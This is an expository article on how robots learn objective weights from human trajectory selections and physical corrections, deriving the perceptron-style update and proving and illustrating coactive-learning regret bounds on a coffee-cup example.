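# Learning robot objectives from human corrections and selections, and what regret bounds show

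## How a person teaches a robot by choosing or correcting trajectories

A robot that works near people has to move in ways they accept, but few people could write down exactly what they accept. One branch of robot learning lets people react to the robot's own plans instead. The robot proposes a motion, and a person either picks a better one from a few alternatives or moves the arm onto a better path. The robot then revises its estimate of what the person wants. This estimate is an objective, a rule that scores every motion the robot could make.

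Planning software can find many collision-free paths for a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee across a table with an open laptop on it. Most people would object to the paths that tilt the cup, pass directly over the keyboard, or swing hot coffee close to whoever is sitting there. Researchers have used such scenes repeatedly. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, for example, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) had people push a robot arm to teach it to hold a cup upright, to carry it closer to the table, and to go around a laptop instead of over it.

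### Trajectories, features and weights

A trajectory is the robot's full planned motion for one task. The context is the task and its surroundings, including what the robot is holding, what is on the table, and where people are sitting. A trajectory that suits an empty table may be a bad one once somebody puts a laptop there.

To compare trajectories, the robot measures certain properties of each one, its features. The simulated coffee scene of Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, has four that matter: horizontal distance from the laptop, horizontal distance from the human, height above the table, and how upright the cup stays. Each feature has a weight, a number saying how much it counts. The score multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results:

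score(x, y) = w · φ(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the context, y the trajectory, φ(x, y) the vector of feature values and w the vector of weights. The weights set fixed trade-offs between features. If uprightness has twice the weight of laptop distance, gaining two units of laptop distance always offsets losing one unit of uprightness. Real preferences are probably less regular, but the features can capture some of the irregularity, because the score only has to be linear in the features, which can themselves be as complex as the designer likes.

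*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with fairly elaborate features. The system labels objects with attributes such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid or electronic, so a laptop counts as both fragile and electronic. When the carried object comes close to another object or passes above it, the system records the distance along three axes and whether the other object lies underneath. It keeps separate weights for each pairing of attributes, so what it learns about water and a laptop can also apply to other liquids near other electronic devices. A further 75 features describe the posture of the arm, the tilt and wobble of the object, and its distance from the goal and from nearby surfaces.

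### Why people do not simply state the weights or show the motion

With the six attributes just listed, the pairings alone need 144 weights, on top of the 75. People don't have opinions about that many numbers, and even specialists struggle with much shorter lists. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods for writing robot objectives as computer code, describes the work as laborious and error-prone even for expert designers. Language models now write such code, typically far better than people do, but most of what they produce is still a weighted sum whose coefficients need many rounds of tuning. A controller can also score well while behaving badly. Among 67 controllers trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two authors who watched them judged all nine unnatural. A hand-scripted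 controller that hopped along facing backwards scored about as well.

A manufacturer also could not set the weights permanently, because people differ in what they want. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same person's objective can change from task to task and even from day to day.

A person can instead demonstrate the right motion and let the robot infer the weights from it. This is hard for an arm with many joints, because the demonstrator has to get the configuration of the whole arm right at every moment, not just the path of the hand. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), eight people guided an arm by hand through three tasks, and the robot then replayed the recordings. Replay succeeded 88% of the time for dropping a peg into a bowl, 83% for touching a point with a probe and 58% for winding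 a cable. Every participant found hand-guiding the easiest of the three teaching methods (the others were a joystick and hand gestures). The study is small, but the test was also easy, since the robot only had to repeat a recorded motion under the conditions of the recording.

Even a successful demonstration can mislead the robot. In Merker and colleagues' opening example, a person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and lets the distance from the laptop vary between demonstrations. The robot cannot tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy with other things. Under their model, when the demonstrator pays no attention to a feature, every possible weight on it explains the demonstrations equally well.

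People can usually judge a motion when they see it. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that users can tell whether a given trajectory is the desired one, even when they can neither write down the weights nor demonstrate the ideal trajectory.

### The learning loop

Jain and colleagues use that ability in a repeated cycle. The robot receives a context, samples a set of trajectories with a planner and ranks them by its current weights. The person either lets the robot carry out the top-ranked trajectory or provides a better one. The robot then shifts its weights towards the features of the better trajectory, using a rule derived in the next section, and the cycle repeats with the same task or a new one. Early proposals can be far from acceptable, so users watch them in a simulator before the real arm moves.

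The person's answer tells the robot only that the new trajectory is better than the old one, not by how much or whether it is the best available. Jain and colleagues reserve the word "expert" for someone who could demonstrate the best trajectory, and they design their system for everyone else. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, interpret corrections with similar caution. A corrected motion may be just an acceptable recovery from a bad situation, so the robot should conclude only that the person prefers it to the motion it replaced.

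The theory assumes that the person's feedback reflects a true objective, which assigns a score to each trajectory. Nobody observes this objective directly, and the person need not be able to state it or to score any single trajectory.

The general scheme is called coactive learning and comes from web search. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, considered a search engine that returns documents in the order A, B, C, D, after which the user clicks on B and D. The clicks suggest that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C. This ranking is probably not the best possible, but it is better than the engine's, and the learning algorithm needs only such improvements. The algorithm also tolerates some feedback that makes the ranking worse, and the regret bounds show how much this can reduce performance.

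In Jain and colleagues' robot version, feedback improves the next proposal, but Bajcsy and colleagues wanted it to improve the current motion. A conventional compliant controller lets a person push the arm aside but returns it to its original path when the person lets go, so someone who wants the robot to carry a mug lower has to keep pushing until the task ends. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot treats the push as evidence about the objective, replans immediately and carries the mug low for the rest of the way.

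### Three channels for feedback

Jain and colleagues built their system on two robots, a Baxter for grocery checkout and a PR2 for household chores, and gave users three ways to respond to a proposed trajectory.

In re-ranking, a touch screen shows the robot's top few trajectories. The user watches them in order of predicted score and clicks on the first one that is better than the top-ranked trajectory. In one example, the robot has to move a carton of eggs, and the user chooses the second trajectory, which keeps the eggs upright and near the supporting surface.

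With "zero-G" feedback, the user takes hold of the Baxter's wrist and the robot's motors start to cancel the weight of the arm, making it light enough to steer by hand. Rather than performing the whole task, the user moves a single waypoint (an intermediate pose on the planned path) to a better place, for instance because the plan brings a knife too close to some flowers.

The PR2's hardware has no zero-G mode, so its users drag the faulty waypoint to a new position on screen in a visualisation tool called Rviz. The earlier conference version, *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement* (Jain, Wojcik and colleagues, 2013), had only re-ranking and zero-G.

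Re-ranking is a selection because the person picks from the trajectories the robot shows. Zero-G and waypoint dragging both count here as physical corrections, because the person re-poses the arm and so creates a trajectory the robot had not offered. Dragging involves no contact with the real arm, but the robot receives the same input, an old waypoint and a new one.

Selecting a trajectory takes little effort, but the person can only choose from the list. If all the trajectories on the screen are bad and the robot has already ranked them correctly, the person has nothing useful to click. Jain and colleagues recommend zero-G in this situation, and also for getting an untrained robot started and for fixing small errors in a good plan. When correcting a robot, someone who pushes a mug down towards the table may accidentally tilt it too, and Losey and colleagues found that a robot that learns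 from every aspect of a push can learn things the person never intended. The person may also overshoot, and Jin and colleagues note that this risk grows as the robot gets closer to the desired motion, because the range of pushes that still improve the motion shrinks.

Inattention can also affect selections, because a person comparing two trajectories may overlook the feature that the robot is uncertain about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by having the robot tell the person, before each choice, which features to look at.

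### A small example

A context with three possible trajectories and two features is enough to illustrate most of what follows. The first feature is clearance from the laptop and the second is how upright the cup stays, both scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Trajectory A goes wide around the laptop, but the arm has to stretch so far that the cup tips. Trajectory B keeps the cup perfectly level but carries it directly over the keyboard. Trajectory C is a compromise between the two. The person cares twice as much about keeping the cup upright as about clearing the laptop, so the true weights are (1, 2).

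| Trajectory | Features (clearance, uprightness) | True score | Shortfall from the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1 | 1.1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.1 |
| C | (0.7, 0.7) | 1 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot's current weights are (3, 1), which put far too much emphasis on the laptop. It scores A at 3, C at 2.8 and B at 1, so it proposes A. On a re-ranking screen, the person would watch A, then C, and click on C. A person correcting the arm by hand might also end up at C, or they might straighten the cup completely and let the arm drift over the laptop, which gives B. B is not the best trajectory, but it is still valid feedback because the person scores B at 2 and A at 1.

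### Regret and weight error

Regret measures how much the person loses by getting the robot's choice instead of the best one. For a single round, it is the true score of the best trajectory minus the true score of the robot's trajectory, as in the last column of the table. Over many rounds, one can add up or average these losses. A robot that proposes A, then B, then C in three successive rounds has a total regret of 1.2 and an average regret of 0.4. Jain and colleagues use the average, so their measure covers the robot's whole lifetime, including its early mistakes. Other work applies the term only to the final result. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) uses regret to compare the robot's final learned trajectory with the ideal one.

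Weight error is the distance between the learned weights and the true weights. The weights (1, 2) and (10, 20) rank all trajectories identically, so a robot that learned (10, 20) when the true weights were (1, 2) would have made no mistake. Researchers therefore fix the scale before comparing, for example by scaling every weight vector to length one. *CRED* (2026), a study of how to choose the trajectory pairs that people compare, does this with its true weights. On that scale, the robot's (3, 1) is about 0.77 from the true (1, 2). The largest possible distance is 2, for weights that point in exactly the opposite direction.

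The robot can't compute either number, because both require the true objective. Experimenters can compute them if they simulate the person or give real participants an objective to teach. Bajcsy and colleagues, for example, showed participants the motion that the robot was supposed to learn. When participants follow their own preferences, experimenters have to rely on indirect tests. Wang and Fitzgerald used 876 corrections from 120 people to check whether their learned scores could predict the person's goal and when the next correction would come.

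Regret measures how well the robot acts on the tasks it meets, while weight error measures how closely the learned objective matches the one behind the person's feedback. Jin and colleagues object to relying on regret alone because it depends only on the scores of the robot's trajectories and cannot directly show whether the learned objective approaches the true one. Acting well on familiar tasks may be enough for a robot that will only ever work at one checkout counter, but not for one that moves to a new kitchen, where the choice may depend on a trade-off that no earlier task tested.

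## From a selection or a push to new weights

Jain and colleagues adapted Shivaswamy and Joachims's Preference Perceptron to robot arms. Their version, the Trajectory Preference Perceptron, updates the robot's weights with one line of arithmetic. Bajcsy and colleagues started with a model of why people push robots and, after a series of approximations, arrived at nearly the same update. Their derivation shows how much the robot has to ignore for the rule to be this simple.

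### The perceptron update

Let w be the robot's current weights, y the trajectory it proposes in context x, and ȳ the better one that the person answers with. The robot takes the features of the person's trajectory, subtracts the features of its own, and adds the result to its weights:

new w = w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y)

All weights start at zero. A feature gains weight if the person's trajectory has more of it than the robot's, and loses weight if it has less. If the person accepts the proposal, the two trajectories are identical and the weights do not change. The same rule applies to selections and physical corrections because it uses only the features of two complete trajectories.

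If Δ is the feature vector of the person's trajectory minus that of the robot's, then under the old weights w the person's trajectory scores w · Δ points more than the robot's. This score difference is usually negative because the robot proposed the trajectory it scored highest. Under the new weights, the score difference is (w + Δ) · Δ, which equals the old one plus the squared length of Δ. Every update therefore raises the score of the person's trajectory relative to the robot's, but one update may not be enough to reverse their order, and a third trajectory may score highest.

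Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, obtain the same rule by gradient descent. They take one gradient step to reduce the difference between two scores, the robot's score for its own trajectory minus its score for the person's. In their version, a learning rate α multiplies Δ to set the size of the step.

The robot never reuses old feedback. Jain and colleagues compare their algorithm with an online version of Maximum Margin Planning, an earlier method designed for optimal demonstrations. That version treats every answer as the best possible trajectory and refits the weights to all the answers so far each round. If people make only partial improvements, those answers become contradictory examples of what is best. The perceptron avoids this because it needs each answer to be only an improvement.

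### The update on the three trajectories

In the example from the previous section, the features (clearance, uprightness) are (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (0.7, 0.7) for C, and the true weights are (1, 2).

| Round | Weights | Scores of A, B, C | Robot proposes | Person answers | Change in weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | A | C | (−0.3, 0.7) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.7) | −0.3, 0.7, 0.28 | B | C | (0.7, −0.3) |
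| 3 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4, 0.4, 0.56 | C | accepts | none |

In round 1 all scores are tied, and the robot takes A because it comes first in the list. The person gives up 0.3 of clearance to gain 0.7 of uprightness, and the subtraction turns that loss into a negative weight on clearance. For one round the robot therefore treats closeness to the laptop as an advantage, which the person never wanted. The next answer corrects this. From round 3 the robot proposes C every time, and its total regret stays at 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.

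Less helpful feedback would slow learning only a little. If the person answers A with B, which is better but not best, the weights become (−1, 1) and the robot proposes B. The person then has to answer with C twice before the weights reach (0.4, 0.4), and total regret rises to 1.3. The next section proves a general regret bound for feedback that is imperfect in less convenient ways.

The final weights are equal, although the person cares twice as much about uprightness. Once the robot proposes C, it gets no more feedback that could correct the weights.

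If the weights start at zero, the learning rate makes no difference here, because doubling it doubles every weight and doesn't change the ranking. The rate does matter if the robot starts with nonzero weights. Starting from (3, 1) with a learning rate of 1, the robot changes its proposal from A to C after the person answers C once. With a rate of 0.1, the person has to answer C four times.

### A push as evidence about hidden weights

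A click on a screen gives the robot a complete trajectory, while a push in the middle of a motion gives it only a force at one moment. Bajcsy and colleagues, and Losey and colleagues in the longer 2021 account, ask how a robot should ideally respond to that force if the person has a reason for applying it.

They formulate this as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting step by step while part of the situation is hidden. The robot knows the position and velocity of its joints, but the vector of true weights is hidden from it. At each moment the reward is w · φ − λ‖u‖², where u is the person's force, expressed as torques on the joints, and λ measures how much the person dislikes having to push.

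The robot learns from a push using an observation model, which gives the probability of each possible push for each possible set of weights. Bajcsy and colleagues make this probability proportional to exp(Q), where Q is the total reward that would follow if the person pushed this way now and the robot behaved perfectly afterwards. Someone who wants the mug low will probably push down, might push down at an angle, and is unlikely to push up. A conventional compliant controller corresponds to a model in which all pushes are equally likely whatever the weights are, so a push carries no information about the weights.

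Solving this problem exactly for a real arm takes far too long, because the robot has to react while the person is still touching it. The researchers therefore solve a simplified version of the problem.

Losey and colleagues first let the robot plan as if it would learn the true weights at the next instant. This assumption, known as QMDP, separates estimating the weights from choosing a motion. It gives the robot no reason to experiment, for example by moving in a way that would provoke an informative correction. The robot also does not anticipate further pushes, which the researchers welcome because a robot should not count on people to move it.

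Next, the robot keeps only the most probable weight vector instead of a probability for every vector, so it no longer has a measure of how uncertain its estimate is.

The third simplification replaces policies with trajectories. A policy would specify an action for every state the arm could reach. The robot instead plans one path from start to goal, so it has no planned action for most of the places where a person might push it. It follows the path with a compliant controller and replans whenever the weights change. Losey and colleagues always replan from the start of the task. If they replanned from the arm's current position, the person would feel no resistance and couldn't tell whether the robot still needed correcting.

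### From a push to an intended trajectory

The same move from policies to trajectories makes the push itself easier to interpret. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that it stands for an intended trajectory, which they obtain by deforming the robot's plan:

y_H = y_R + μ A⁻¹ U

Here y_R is the robot's planned trajectory and y_H the intended one. U contains the person's force at the current moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets how far a given force bends the path. The matrix A determines the shape of the bend by linking each waypoint to its neighbours. For example, a path might have five waypoints and fixed ends, with A penalising changes in velocity between the old path and the new one. A push that lowers the middle waypoint by 10 cm then lowers the waypoints on either side by 5 cm, whereas without the links only the middle waypoint would move.

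The bend is a guess about what the person wants. They may have meant a brief dip or a lower path all the way to the goal, but the formula produces the same bend for either. It also can't express preferences about timing, and Losey and colleagues think that handling those may require a return to policies. Because the bend grows with the force, a harder push changes the weights more, even if the person is simply strong. A later section describes how Jin and colleagues avoid this by using only the direction of the correction.

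With an intended trajectory in hand, the observation model becomes

P(y_H | y_R, w) ∝ exp( w · Φ(y_H) − λ‖y_H − y_R‖² )

where Φ adds up the features along the trajectory. Turning this into a true probability means dividing by a total over every trajectory the person could have intended. The researchers approximate the total with Laplace's method, a second-order expansion around the robot's own plan. In the result, all those alternatives shrink to one, and only the comparison between y_H and y_R remains. The expansion works best if the robot's plan is already close to optimal under the weights in question. People tend to push when it isn't.

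Two assumptions complete the derivation. Each push is independent of the others once the weights are given, which throws away any plan that connects them. And before the task starts, the true weights follow a bell curve with variance α around the robot's initial guess. The most probable weights are then those that maximise

Σ w · [Φ(y_H) − Φ(y_R)] − ‖w − w_start‖² / 2α

with the sum running over all pushes so far. Setting the derivative to zero gives

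new w = w + α [Φ(y_H) − Φ(y_R)]

This is the perceptron update with a learning rate, α, that is larger when the robot is less sure of its initial weights, so a less certain robot takes larger steps. If the person's trajectory were the old plan with one waypoint moved, the rule would match coactive learning exactly. The rule would be online Maximum Margin Planning without its loss function if the person instead gave a complete new demonstration.

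To see how much the approximations increase regret, Losey and colleagues simulated a point robot carrying coffee in two dimensions. They allowed only two possible weights so that they could compute the full QMDP solution for comparison. When the simulated person pushed as the observation model predicts, normalised regret was 0.55 for the full QMDP solution and 0.62 for the simple update, a small difference. But two possible weights are very few. Both robots also planned as if they would know the weights a moment later, so the experiment can't show how much a robot loses by never acting to learn the weights.

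They also checked whether the robot needs weights at all, since it could adopt the deformed trajectory as its new plan. Each push then fixes one stretch of the path. A robot that updated its weights replanned the whole route. It had learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections, while the robot that only deformed its trajectory needed more than four to get onto the desired path.

### Keeping the uncertainty

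Suppose a person pushes the coffee away from a laptop, and the push happens to move it away from a table beside the laptop too. The robot learns to avoid both. The evidence about the table is much weaker, because the person may have had no view about it, but a single best estimate doesn't show this difference.

Losey and O'Malley recover this information with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The update is the same except that a matrix K replaces the learning rate. K is larger for weights the robot is unsure about and smaller if the feedback is noisy. The robot also keeps a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the errors in the weights are related.

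The robot can use the covariance in two ways. While a person is still available, it can choose the start position or virtual scene that should reduce its uncertainty most, even before it knows what the correction will be. A laptop far from the planned path doesn't help, because no small correction would change the laptop feature. Once the person has left, the robot can plan cautiously by preparing for the worst case among its best estimate and the weights one standard deviation away in each direction.

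The filter requires a stronger assumption about people than the perceptron does. The perceptron requires only that the corrected trajectory be an improvement, while the filter treats it as an attempt at the best trajectory, with random error. Losey and O'Malley tested this with simulated users who broke the filter's assumption by moving only the worst waypoint, and the filter still learned faster than the perceptron. Neither method helps if the robot lacks the relevant feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that even methods that track uncertainty assume the robot can represent the true objective.

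### Selections and corrections as noisy choices

The exponential in the observation model comes from the Boltzmann model of choice, which also covers selections. A person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r is the true score, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random. With the three trajectories of the example, β = 1 gives 15% for A, 40% for B and 45% for C. At β = 10 the person almost never picks A, but still picks B rather than C about 27% of the time, because the two differ by only 0.1. Serious mistakes are rare in this model and trivial ones are common.

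Doubling all the weights has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling β. It is therefore impossible to tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or chooses carefully. This is another reason to fix the scale of the weights before comparing them.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the model by assuming we know only how far a person's choices fall short of the best score on average. Of all the probability distributions that fit this fact, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning that it builds in the least additional information. A larger average shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

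Jeon and colleagues also give a method for interpreting almost any kind of feedback, which is to specify the options the person was choosing from and the trajectory each option stands for. In a comparison, the options are the trajectories on the screen, and each stands for itself. In a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and each stands for the deformed trajectory it would produce. They treat the feedback in Jain and colleagues' system as a case with only two options, the robot's trajectory and the person's improvement on it.

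The choice of option set matters a lot. Let w₁ > 0 be the weight on clearance and w₂ the weight on uprightness. Suppose the person never makes mistakes (β is infinite). The robot proposes A, and the person moves the arm.

| Assumed options | If the person's answer is C | If the person's answer is B |
|---|---|---|
| Robot's trajectory and the person's answer | w₂ ≥ 0.43 w₁ | w₂ ≥ w₁ |
| All three trajectories | 0.43 w₁ ≤ w₂ ≤ 2.33 w₁ | w₂ ≥ 2.33 w₁ |

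The true w₂ is twice w₁. If the person answers C, a robot that assumes the larger option set narrows down the weights and keeps the true ones. If they stop at B, which is still a good improvement, the robot rules out the true weights. With a finite β, it would only lower their probability. Jeon and colleagues call a wrong assumption about the option set a major concern, because nobody observes the options behind a push.

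Selections are safer, but not entirely safe, because the same click can support different comparisons. In Jain and colleagues' standard re-ranking, people stop at the first trajectory that beats the top one. They may never look at the rest, so their click supports a comparison only with the top one. In another version they watch all five and click on the best, which supports a comparison with the other four.

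A person who switches a robot off when they could have corrected it has also chosen between types of feedback. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near lava where every available correction still led through the lava. A robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. When the simulated person had not weighed the alternatives, this extra inference increased regret.

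Once each type of feedback has a probability model, combining them is simple. Mehta and Losey describe the usual approach in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. When the features are known, the robot multiplies the probabilities of the demonstrations, corrections and rankings under each candidate set of weights, then multiplies the result by the prior. Mehta and Losey's own method does not assume known features. It trains a neural network to score the person's input above variations of it, which the robot generates automatically and treats as alternatives the person rejected.

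### Updating one weight or all of them

The update above changes the weight on every feature that moved, so if a person accidentally tilts the mug during a correction, the robot learns that tilting is fine. Losey and colleagues call this all-at-once learning. They propose instead one-at-a-time learning, in which the robot assumes each correction is about a single feature.

To find that feature, the robot would ideally compute how adjusting each weight separately would change its best trajectory, and choose the weight whose effect looks most like the correction. That takes too long in real time, so Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight of the feature that the correction changed most. The features need comparable scales, or changing the units could change which feature the robot picks.

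On the three trajectories, the first answer would produce the weights (0, 0.7) instead of (−0.3, 0.7), and the second would produce (0.7, 0.7). The robot reaches C in the same number of rounds and never gets the absurd negative weight on clearance. But it also discards the information that the person was willing to give up some clearance. If a correction is about two features, the person has to push again to correct the second. In studies with people, described later, one-at-a-time learning did better when several weights were wrong, and results were mixed when only one was.

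### Pushes that belong together

Some corrections make sense only as a series. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm towards the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and pushing the other then restores its shape. A robot that treats the pushes as independent infers from the first push that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

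Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence. For each candidate set of weights, they add up the scores of the trajectories after each push, with a factor that can give older pushes less influence, and subtract a penalty for the person's total effort. They then compare this total with the highest total possible under the same weights with the same number of pushes. Weights become more probable if the person's total is close to that maximum.

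Finding the best sequence takes a lot of computation because both the timing and the force of each push can vary. The researchers try random timings, optimise the forces for each, and store the results before the task begins. The robot can then update during the motion, but only over a list of candidate weights fixed in advance.

Nine people each corrected the two arms in five trials, and the robot had to identify which of three objectives they had been told to teach. It was right 82% of the time when it considered the sequence of pushes, 53% when it looked only at the final trajectory, and 31%, no better than guessing, when it treated the pushes separately. The task favoured the sequence method because no single push could fix it. In a simpler simulation with one robot, where people could correct the path almost perfectly, the final trajectory was about as informative as the sequence.

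These methods all start from the moment of contact, but Wang and Fitzgerald also use what happened before it. They assume that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in, so each moment before the intervention is ranked above the next. They take 30 more comparisons from the correction itself by pairing points on the new path with points on the path it replaced. Using the comparisons from before the push, they predicted the time of the intervention with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds using those from the correction.

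The same data give some reason to doubt the linear score. Wang and Fitzgerald used the point-by-point comparisons to infer where the person wanted the object to go. A linear function of the features gave a mismatch of 1.57, where zero is perfect, and a small neural network reduced it to 0.07. They have not yet used the learned values to plan a robot's motion.

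## The proof that average regret shrinks

In the three-trajectory example, the robot stopped making mistakes after two corrections. That could have been luck, since the task never changed and the person always answered with the best trajectory. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a much more general result about the same update. If the person's answers are good enough on average, the robot's average regret falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds, even if every round brings a new task. They extended the proof to several related algorithms in *Coactive Learning* (2015), and Jain and colleagues adapted it to robot trajectories. The proof takes about ten lines and uses little more than dot products.

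### Regret in terms of a score the robot never sees

Let w⋆ be the true weights. In round t the robot receives a context xₜ and proposes a trajectory yₜ, although the best one in that context would have been yₜ⋆. Average regret over T rounds is

REG = (1/T) Σ [ w⋆ · φ(xₜ, yₜ⋆) − w⋆ · φ(xₜ, yₜ) ]

with the sum running over all T rounds. Every term contains w⋆, so the theorem limits a quantity that neither the robot nor its user can observe.

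No term can be negative, because no trajectory scores higher than the best one. A good round can't cancel out a bad one, so the average can be close to zero only if large mistakes are rare.

### How much the person has to improve the trajectory

It isn't enough for each answer to be slightly better than the proposal. Someone who moved the cup one millimetre further from the laptop each time would always be improving the trajectory, and the robot might still take for ever to learn. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore require each answer to close a fixed fraction of the gap between the robot's trajectory and the best one. If ȳₜ is the person's answer, they call the feedback strictly alpha-informative when

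w⋆ · φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − w⋆ · φ(xₜ, yₜ) ≥ α [ w⋆ · φ(xₜ, yₜ⋆) − w⋆ · φ(xₜ, yₜ) ]

for some α above 0 and no greater than 1. The left side is the improvement and the bracket on the right is the gap. When the robot proposes A in the example, the gap is 1.1 points. Answering with C closes all of it, so α can be 1. Answering with B gains 1 point, so α can be at most 0.91. Alpha describes the feedback and has nothing to do with the learning rate, for which Losey and O'Malley use the same letter.

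The closer a proposal is to perfect, the less the correction has to improve it, and a perfect proposal needs no correction. This makes the condition more realistic, though people overshoot small corrections most easily.

Real people don't close the same fraction every time, and sometimes they make the trajectory worse. Slack, written ξₜ, covers these cases:

improvement ≥ α × gap − ξₜ

If the robot proposes C and the person carelessly moves the arm to B, the improvement is −0.1 and the gap is zero, so the slack has to be 0.1. Any feedback satisfies the condition with enough slack, so the important quantity is how much slack a person's feedback needs. Shivaswamy and Joachims allowed only positive slack in their 2012 paper, but their 2015 version also allows negative slack, so an unusually helpful answer can make up for a poor one.

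Jain and colleagues use a weaker condition, expected alpha-informative feedback. For each proposal, only the average improvement over the answers the user might give has to satisfy the inequality. The user can then make some proposals worse, as long as their answers help enough on average.

Web search provides some evidence that people give feedback of this kind. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 undergraduates who each answered ten questions with Google. For each question, they took the first list of results and moved everything the student had clicked to the top. Five assessors had ranked the results by relevance, and by their rankings the new list was better in about 60% of cases and worse in about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. Clicks were still informative when the experimenters reversed the results or swapped the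 first two. The study tests only whether the feedback is an improvement, not what fraction of the gap it closes, and clicking a link is much easier than re-posing a robot arm.

### The proof

Let R be the maximum length of any feature vector, and let Δₜ = φ(xₜ, ȳₜ) − φ(xₜ, yₜ) be the change to the robot's weights in round t. The weights start at zero.

The first half of the proof shows that the weights grow slowly. Expanding the square gives

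‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2 wₜ · Δₜ + ‖Δₜ‖²

The middle term is twice the lead that the person's answer has over the robot's proposal according to the robot's own weights. The robot proposed the trajectory it scored highest, so this lead is zero or negative. The last term is at most 4R², because two vectors of length R or less can differ by at most 2R. The squared length therefore grows by no more than 4R² per round, and after T rounds

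‖w_T₊₁‖ ≤ 2R√T

Each change is either at right angles to the current weights or points partly against them, so the changes can't all point in the same direction. If they did, the length could grow in proportion to T.

The second half connects the weights to the person's true score. The final weights are the sum of all the changes, so

w⋆ · w_T₊₁ = Σ w⋆ · Δₜ

Each term on the right is the true improvement the person made in one round, so the left side equals the total improvement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The total improvement is therefore at most ‖w⋆‖ × 2R√T, and the average improvement per round is at most 2R‖w⋆‖/√T.

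So far the proof has assumed nothing about the quality of the person's answers. It shows that the average true score of the robot's proposals is at most 2R‖w⋆‖/√T below the average true score of those answers. If the person kept making large improvements, the weights would grow in the direction of w⋆ faster than the first half of the proof allows, so large improvements must become rare.

Alpha and slack are needed only to get from the person's answers to the best trajectories. Rearranging the condition on the feedback gives

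gap ≤ (improvement + ξₜ) / α

Averaging this over all rounds, and inserting the limit on average improvement, gives the theorem:

REG ≤ 2R‖w⋆‖ / (α√T) + (1/αT) Σ ξₜ

The slack has to enter with a plus sign, since worse feedback should weaken the guarantee. Jain and colleagues print a minus sign in the rearranged line in their appendix. This appears to be a misprint, because their definition of slack implies a plus and their final bound has one.

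For expected alpha-informative feedback, the same steps work with averages over the person's possible answers. The only addition is Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average length of the weights is at most the square root of their average squared length. The result bounds the robot's expected regret, so regret can still exceed the bound in an unlucky run of answers.

### The bound applied to the example

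This example assumes the person always answers with C. The longest feature vectors have length 1, so R = 1 in the proof.

| After round | Robot's weights | Squared length | Limit on squared length (4R²T) | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.3, 0.7) | 0.58 | 4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.32 | 8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.32 | 400 | 1.2 |

In round 2, the correction points against the current weight vector strongly enough that adding it makes the vector shorter. Regret is 1.1 in the first round, 0.1 in the second and zero from then on, so the average after 100 rounds is 0.012. The true weight vector (1, 2) has length √5, or about 2.24. With α = 1 and no slack, the theorem limits the average to 2 × 2.24 / 10, or about 0.45.

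The bound is 37 times the actual value. Cauchy–Schwarz is almost exact, and nearly all of the difference comes from the length of the weights, which could have reached 20 but stayed at 0.57. The proof allows for a large correction in every round, but this robot needed only two corrections. The weights don't change when the person accepts the proposal, so we can bound their length by counting only the corrections, which lowers the bound on average regret to 0.063.

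The algorithm doesn't use α or slack, so an analyst can choose α after the run. It is better to count a single lapse as slack than to lower α for the whole run. Suppose the person answers the first proposal with B and all later ones with C. Setting α to 0.91 removes the need for slack but raises the limit to 0.49. With α = 1, the first answer needs a slack of 0.1, which adds only 0.001 when averaged over 100 rounds, so the limit stays at about 0.45.

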